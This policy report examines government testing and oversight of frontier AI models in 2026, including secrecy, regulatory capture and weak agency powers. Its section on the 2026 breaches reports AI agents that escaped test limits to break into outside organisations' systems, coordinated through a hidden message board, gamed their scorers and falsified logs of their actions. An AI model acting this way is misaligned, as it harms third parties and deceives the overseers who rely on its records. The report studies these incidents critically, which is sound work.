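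The selection criteria and the list of partners remain unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A rural hospital without security engineers might gain little from using a covered model itself, and a security firm with early access could help it more by checking its systems.

### What do the agencies gain?

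Agencies gain expertise by working with the engineers who built a model. They also want to use the models in their own work, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose models the government tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the executive order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that federal agencies were already eager to use Mythos.

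Testing models early gives agencies time to protect their systems, if they have enough staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, a policy researcher, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. The shorter period that industry wanted makes the work easier to manage but leaves less time to find problems in each model. Collecting sensitive details about several models also makes the agencies a more attractive target for hackers.

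The government's leverage was clearest in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic temporarily disabled both models and made changes to address the administration's objections. Later that month, OpenAI restricted its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department's leverage over Anthropic didn't come from the voluntary testing agreements, but officials can learn from testing when to use powers like export controls and what changes to demand.

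### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was one of the best-connected companies in the network, yet it had the most public conflict with the government. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time the government had done this to an American company. According to CNN, the label barred the military and organizations working with it from using Anthropic's products.

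Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also planned to phase out government use of Anthropic's tools over six months. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". The dispute also affected the testing centre, which pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares in it to take the job.

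Cooperation continued alongside the dispute:

| 2026 | Cooperation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic renegotiates its testing agreement | Two lawsuits over the dispute remain open |
| June | Trump says Anthropic has "behaved very responsibly" | The Commerce Department restricts two of its models |
| August | Anthropic attends the White House briefing | Anthropic and the Pentagon are still in court |

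Helping one part of the government didn't protect Anthropic from another. The Pentagon objected to the company's position on how the military could use its models, so sharing more test results would not have resolved the dispute. Anthropic's contacts may have helped it regain permission to offer its two restricted models by the end of June, but only after weeks of intense negotiations. Whether those contacts made a difference is unclear, because there is no similar case involving a less connected company to compare.

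### Capture through information

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the decisions of the public body that oversees it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without corruption, because officials who depend on a company to explain its technology may come to see the risks as the company does.

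Suppose a developer tells officials that it defines a dangerous model as one that can complete a cyberattack alone. They build a test around that definition, and the developer's model passes. Nobody asks a hospital's security team, which might have warned them that a model is also dangerous if it helps a human attacker work twice as fast. The test misses an important risk, even though everything the developer said could be true.

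The December meeting shows why capture is hard to detect. According to Mediafax, company representatives and officials reaffirmed the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. Officials may have checked this thoroughly, but the AI companies that made the discoveries had an interest in reassuring the public. In the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, the institute's Aya Ibrahim complains that there is "no visibility" into who is shaping the testing framework. Without knowing what each company asked for, outsiders can't easily distinguish capture from good advice.

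The evidence fits some industry influence over the government better than complete capture. Companies got a shorter review and helped draft the rules, but the government also restricted Anthropic's models and rejected Amodei's position on open weights. The companies' interests also conflict, so the government can't give all of them what they want.

Officials can reply that they have to consult the people who understand the technology. The administration's AI security work accelerated in April after Anthropic warned that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws. If officials had refused to talk to Anthropic, they would have known less and might have written tests that measured the wrong abilities. Cairncross argues that a flexible framework encourages companies to share information, and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The 48-hour claim is probably an exaggeration,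 because a law could require testing and let experts update the tests.

Officials need developers' expertise to understand what models can do, but that doesn't justify letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable. On that question, officials should also consult smaller developers, independent researchers and organizations that attackers might target. Anthropic may know best which flaws Mythos can find, but a hospital knows better how long it needs to fix them.

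## How did the channels work when AI agents breached outside systems in 2026?

AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organizations' systems during training or testing in 2026. Several of the breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months, and OpenAI then waited at least ten days before telling the Australian government about one of them. The warning that helped another developer most was OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own records and find three breaches by 24 July.

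### Five cases, from breach to disclosure

"Unknown" in this table means that the company reports and news coverage discussed here give no date.

| Case | Breach | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the breach itself | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
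| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | Late September, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April, exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July, but one could not be reached | Unknown | 30 July |
| Meta and one company | Unknown | Unknown, possibly late July | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
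| Google and three companies | May | Unknown, possibly late July | Notice given, date unknown | Notice given, date unknown | 18 September, after a press report |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and Anthropic's dates come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives the dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* covers Google.

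These are only the best-documented cases. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Failures to detect

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. At the Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without his company's email. Victims that miss a breach depend on the developer to notice what its agent has done.

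OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the July attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were misusing an internal server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server, and they shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

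OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the agents misbehaving, but the warning didn't reach people who understood it. According to the company's report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know on 5 July that the agents had built a message board, or why that mattered. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in governance as well as in monitoring. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have warned other companies about something their own staff hadn't explained to them.

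OpenAI did warn one outside company quickly. On 6 July, a day after responders found the compromised server, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws to the vendor, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that break out of a test. It has since promised to define which behaviors staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties.

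Evidence of the earliest breach had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Once the company started looking, it found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs in two days. It admits that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic later reported a fourth breach, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The July review may have missed this breach, or the breach may have happened later or outside the tests Anthropic checked.

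### Failures to tell

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. Depending on the exact date, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the breach and another 10 to 40 days to report it by email, so most of the delay came from the failure to detect it.

OpenAI sent that email to a publicly available address. Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, and that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Establishing the facts first would justify a short delay at most. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have checked its own systems for traces of the agent, so earlier notice would probably have helped OpenAI establish what happened.

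OpenAI may also have missed an easy opportunity to tell the Australian government about the breach sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

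Kwon apologized and said OpenAI would now notify organizations even when it had only partial information. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales state government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That was a large improvement, though it came when Australian politicians were already watching the company closely.

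OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Reporting was then at their discretion, and the American state laws probably wouldn't have required it, since nobody was hurt. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies will have to report breaches and that a bill is due in 2027. But the recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government published the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders can't read what it concluded about how government agencies missed the breach.

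Anthropic was faster, contacting victims three days after it found the breaches and publishing its account three days after that. But its notices may have been incomplete. One of its models had uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic notified the registry that had hosted the package and the security company whose credentials the model stole, but its post does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

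Google says it informed the three companies that its Gemini model had broken into, as well as unspecified authorities. It told the public about the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat, Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after entering the companies' systems, in one case by guessing a password. Anthropic had published details of similar breaches seven weeks earlier, including one in which its model also stopped by itself.

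Google also did not regard the breaches as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* If a law required companies to report only misaligned behavior, Google could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Australian recommendation avoids this problem by also naming cyber incidents carried out by agents.

Much less is public about what the US government heard, and when. Anthropic's post mentions no notice to any government. Two members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing after reports of its incident, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Their request, announced on 3 August, suggests they had not yet received a full briefing, though security agencies may have.

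### Did one company's warning reach the others in time?

The first public warning came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had been breached, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of those credentials after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the two companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner,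 before the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Hugging Face was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies could not use the Forum's exchange to compare evidence.

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its review and stop all its cyber evaluations two days later. Anthropic's post credits the disclosure and doesn't mention a warning through the Forum, although both companies are members. They may also have exchanged private warnings, but only the public disclosure can be traced to a result.

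It came too late to prevent Anthropic's earliest breach in April or Google's in May. A warning based on what OpenAI's staff saw in late May would also have been too late for those, but it would have come before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face. To be useful to rivals, the warning would have needed to be fairly general. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection the company didn't know was open, so details of the flaw in OpenAI's server software would not have helped. A message that agents were getting online during tests might have prompted Anthropic to check.

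### Irregular, the evaluator they shared

Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests with the evaluation firm Irregular, as did Meta's and Google's. OpenAI's report places the Hugging Face attack in the company's own test environment, although eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* groups it with the Irregular breaches. OpenAI appears to have had a separate breach during testing with Irregular.

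According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that Irregular had in effect left the models' internet access open. In one exercise, it had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Irregular said the breaches involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor a sophisticated attack. It said it took "immediate action" and had fixed all known problems on its side. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it had a better way to contain them.

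Irregular seems to have warned its clients quickly once it knew about the problem. Anthropic notified the firm on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. If Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic's notice, its warning reached the other companies within four days. Meta published its disclosure on 5 August. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lesson passing from one developer to its rivals through a private channel, in this case a commercial supplier.

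Irregular had less reason for secrecy than evaluators usually do. It could warn its other clients without revealing a flaw in one client's model, because the mistake was largely in its own tests. Its clients also had a direct interest in knowing about the mistake.

Irregular was less open with the public. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, reported on 7 August that the firm would not say whether the problem had affected other developers. Google confirmed six weeks later that it had been affected. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have given the number of affected clients without naming them.

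Sharing an evaluator also spread the original mistake. Irregular could have noticed the open connection in any of several clients' tests, and noticing it in April might have prevented Google's breaches in May. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open until Anthropic checked its records in July, so Irregular could not have warned its other clients before then.

### What METR and Redwood added

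OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, for which they took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and its staff answered their questions.

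The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in its statement of 21 July that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters in practice because a developer that believed OpenAI's explanation might think it enough to keep test answers off the internet.

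In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But developers search these same records for breaches, so an agent that became better at falsifying them could hide one.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Those limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators therefore did not examine why staff had failed to escalate the warnings in May and June, or whether OpenAI could have told Hugging Face sooner. On those questions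 the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and did not verify.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. The report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, partly because the investigators were so open about these terms.

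A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, which would help them find out why agents misbehaved as well as what they did.

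Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its own breaches by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning the review.

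## What can the public, legislators and outside researchers see?

Most of what outsiders know about a new AI model comes from the company that built it. The US government tests many of the same models, but since June 2026 it has published little of what it finds. It has shown AI companies the framework it uses to review models but has refused to release it to the public. Britain's testers publish more, which suggests that security doesn't require as much secrecy as the US maintains.

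### What each audience sees

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, it published a "system card", as companies usually do with a new model. The card describes how Anthropic tested the model and what safeguards it added, so anyone can read the company's own account of the model's dangers. UK AISI, which had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, later published a post on Mythos 5's "unsanctioned agent behaviour". A matching American report was unlikely, because CAISI had to stop publishing, according to news that broke in the same week as the launch.

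After the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, Anthropic could at first restore the model only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for government records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that nobody has made public who these partners were or how officials chose them.

| Audience | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
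|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, British findings and companies' announcements | Most American test results, the August framework and the list of trusted partners |
| Legislators | The same, plus whatever officials and companies agree to tell them | The framework, which Democrats were still seeking in October |
| Independent researchers | Released models, plus whatever a developer chooses to show them | Whether government tests cover the dangers they are studying |
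| Customers | The model they buy and its system card | Whether officials found flaws in it, and which other customers got it early |
| Rival developers | Their own test results and, if officials briefed them, the framework | Each other's government test results |

The public often learns that the government had early access to a model only because the company announces it. In July, for example, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. A customer could conclude that officials had probably examined the model, but not that they were satisfied with what they found.

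Legislators can ask for more information, but they often depend on the same announcements. Ten House members from both parties wrote in September that Congress can't rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They cited OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack as an example.

Independent researchers need a developer's permission to study anything it hasn't released. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them. Researchers also can't see what the government has already tested. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators studying the Hugging Face attack had no way to know whether the framework tests for that kind of behavior. They might therefore repeat the government's work, or skip a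 test because they wrongly assume officials have run it.

Customers have a similar problem. Suppose two companies sell legal software built on the same developer's models, but only one is a trusted partner. That company might have a month's head start in fixing security flaws, and a law firm choosing between them couldn't find this out. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal-software company, supported the lawsuit in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

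### The halt to CAISI's reports

Before June 2026, CAISI published some of its assessments. A letter by Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites one with a title that refers to "shortcomings and risks" in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had also published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

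On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports. The newspaper's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out the 2 June executive order. It came as concern grew that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

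The executive order can explain a short pause, since officials might not want the centre to publish under one set of rules while they were writing another. But the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A dispute over responsibilities may be part of the explanation. Some officials told the Journal's sources that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

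The halt may not have covered Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI and UK AISI had found that the model's guardrails did "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". NIST also lists CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. If both evaluations came out after the instruction, CAISI could still publish on Chinese models. Readers would then see official criticism of foreign models but none of American ones, and might wrongly conclude that the American models had done better.

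Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 30 June Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that more research would help American developers and the people who design tests.

Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify three reported decisions by 1 September:

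- the White House's removal of two of the centre's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls
- the removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies
- the block on its assessment reports

The second decision was to remove a section of the department's website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department took it down in May without explanation. The public lost this official description of who had agreed to testing just before the reports on the test results also became unavailable.

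In November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### The unpublished framework

The White House kept the August framework secret for national security reasons and because the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). But The Next Web reported that in August only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself.

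On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it limits access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Democrats were still asking for the framework two months later, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. As the minority party in both chambers, they could request documents but generally couldn't force the White House to hand them over.

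The government says that Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September. Lawmakers were debating whether to extend them but had not seen the terms on which companies take part in Gold Eagle.

In July, before the framework existed, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were also worried about the US government's lack of openness.

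### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of participants and the legal basis. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal documents. It didn't ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group sued on 1 September, saying the information would soon be out of date because companies release new models every few weeks or months.

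By 15 September the White House science office had released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages show little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The pages do not reveal the framework's rules, thresholds or participants.

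The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. The government did have to provide an index describing what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes:

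| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity law, and privilege |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, sent between 25 June and 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

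The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. In August, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. The government may have classified some or all of the text since. The government also claims that no part of the seven pages could be released separately, which seems doubtful, since officials had already gone over the contents with companies. A judge could settle this by reading the framework in private, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by 6 November.

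In the index, the government says trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes, and its messages identify the partners it has cleared. This fits a process in which developers propose customers and officials approve them, which would give officials more influence than the White House acknowledged in July.

The index also has gaps. It lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle, although the group asked for them. Its only record on the legal basis for the clearinghouse and the framework is the draft order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. Either the government wrote no fuller legal analysis or the search didn't find one.

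### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing test details can help attackers. If a government report described exactly how a model broke into a type of hospital software, criminals could copy the attack before hospitals fixed the flaw. As with the NSA's benchmark, developers could also train a model to do well on a published test.

Companies may share less if they expect officials to publish the results. Two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. A bad test result published in the week before the sale could cost either company a great deal of money, so its lawyers might advise against volunteering the model for testing. However, investors would want to know about that result before buying shares.

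Some evidence suggests that companies can tolerate publication. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements in May, while CAISI was still publishing reports, and OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened about a week before news of the halt. But neither fact shows that a company would accept a critical report on its own unreleased model, and the known CAISI reports on Chinese models didn't depend on the developers' goodwill.

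These reasons justify hiding test questions and unfixed flaws, but not the rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". Agencies often publish draft rules and revise them later, so the fact that the document keeps changing isn't much of a reason to hide it either.

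### Reasons for openness

Nobody outside the process can tell whether the government's tests are good. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that the public can't judge the benchmarks' quality or relevance. Even experts can design a test that misses serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. Outside researchers could point out this weakness if they knew how the test worked.

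If a threshold is secret, officials could raise it so that one company's model fell below it, and the company's rivals would have no way to notice. The same is true of a decision to clear one bank as a trusted partner and turn down another.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt because it has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how it could use their technology. The records released so far don't show any favoritism. But secrecy also hurts officials who have acted fairly, because they can't prove that they did.

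The group sometimes overstates the government's formal power. It describes the government as deciding which models companies may release, but the executive order makes the review voluntary. The description better fits the June restrictions on Anthropic, which were mandatory.

Secrecy could also have a commercial cost. The five senators warned that foreign and American customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. Published rules would help customers judge how likely the government was to restrict a model, though they wouldn't stop it from doing so.

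### What could the government publish safely?

The government could publish its methods, a description of its thresholds and a summary of its findings, while keeping back the details that would help an attacker. The risk differs from one kind of information to another:

| Information | Main risk if published | Possible approach |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's rules and legal basis | Small, because they describe a procedure | Publish them in full |
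| Test methods | Developers could train models for the test | Explain the approach and keep the questions secret |
| Thresholds | Developers could aim just below the limit | Describe the limit in words and keep the exact score secret |
| Test findings | Attackers could exploit flaws that remain unfixed | Publish a summary when the model comes out |
| Trusted partners | Thieves could target organizations with early access | Publish the criteria at once and the names after general release |

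For example, the government could say that its threshold is the ability to break into a typical company's network without human help. A developer would then have a rough idea of whether to ask for a review, but couldn't tune its model to score one point below the limit. A summary of findings could list the version tested, the dangers covered, the number of serious flaws found and how many the developer had fixed, without revealing how to exploit the flaws.

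UK AISI's reports show that part of this approach works. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* disclosed that testers had jailbroken every model, and how much longer this now took, without publishing the jailbreaks. Its post on Mythos 5 named the model and described a specific kind of misbehavior. American developers kept giving UK AISI early access after the trends report came out. The White House's request in September to hold models back was reportedly prompted by concern for the security of American systems, not by the institute's publications.

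The British example is limited because UK AISI's trend figures combine many models, so readers can't tell which developer did worst, and the government won't publish a full list of the models it tests. A company that accepts combined figures may still object to a report that ranks it last. Britain also offers little evidence about publishing thresholds, because UK AISI, unlike the NSA, doesn't decide which models get special handling.

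Someone would also have to check that the summaries were fair, since an agency that wanted to protect a developer could mention the 12 flaws the company had fixed and leave out the one it hadn't. The senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex suggests a way to do this. The agency could write a public summary and a classified report for each test, and legislators with the right clearances could compare the two.

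## Can agencies that depend on developers' cooperation oversee them?

CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can find faults in AI models, but neither can make a developer hand over a model or fix what testers find. They advise developers more than they oversee them. By early December 2026, companies had promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, and members of Congress had proposed letting officials restrict dangerous models, but no federal law required the audits or gave officials that power.

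### What oversight requires

An overseer needs four things:

- Access that the developer can't withdraw, since a company could otherwise stop cooperating just when it has something to hide.
- Skilled staff, because officials who can't judge a test result have to accept the developer's reading of it.
- Freedom to report, so that politicians and companies can't bury bad news.
- Power to act on findings, by ordering a fix or stopping a release.

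American car regulators come close to having all four. In a comparison of car and AI testing, the Associated Press noted that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The agency can also buy the cars it tests, which nobody can do with an unreleased AI model.

| Requirement | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access that developers can't withdraw | No, its agreements are voluntary | No, and the US government can also interfere |
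| Skilled staff | Yes, but few | Yes, more than three times as many |
| Freedom to report | Little, since officials halted its public reports | More, though it doesn't name every model it tests |
| Power to act | None | None, but it seems to have more influence in government |

CAISI is less likely to lose its access than its agreements suggest, because a developer that withdrew would risk its standing with a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. But other officials control those purchases and restrictions, and they may use them for reasons unrelated to safety. Britain has much less leverage over American companies, so a White House request in September was enough to put its early access in doubt.

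### Money, staff and directors

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by counting half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and said UK AISI had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million. Training a single frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even UK AISI's budget is small compared with those of the companies it tests.

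CAISI has a small but good staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI found more but doesn't prove it, because developers write these cards and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

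The centre also had three directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna's August letter treated Fall's departure as another removal by the White House. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, NIST, replaced Fall as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

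A temporary leader doesn't by itself make an agency weak, since UK AISI has had an interim director too. But an acting director who also runs another agency has less time to defend an unwelcome finding, and anyone considering the permanent job would know what happened to Burns.

### Testing without influence

The June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that the centre's findings could have little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the Commerce Department acted, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. The testers worked in the same department as the officials with the legal power to restrict the models,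 but nobody was required to consider their findings.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so her staff's findings can reach the head of government quickly. This influence depends partly on who the adviser is, and a new prime minister could choose someone else.

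### Is the White House silencing the centre or listening to it?

In November, the Associated Press revealed a request that CAISSI's staff report informally to a White House office. The request could weaken the centre or strengthen it.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, which it has largely trusted to police itself. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter to be settled in secret, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

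Others see a chance for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The June episode somewhat supports this view, because the people who made the decision were mostly in or near the White House and hardly used the centre's work. If the centre's staff reported directly to the White House, the next decision might take more account of the evidence.

The centre could gain influence and face interference at the same time, because the White House could listen closely to its findings and still stop the public from reading them. So far there is better evidence for interference. The White House removed a director, and officials halted the centre's reports. The known budget was still $10 million, so the promised influence had not yet brought more money.

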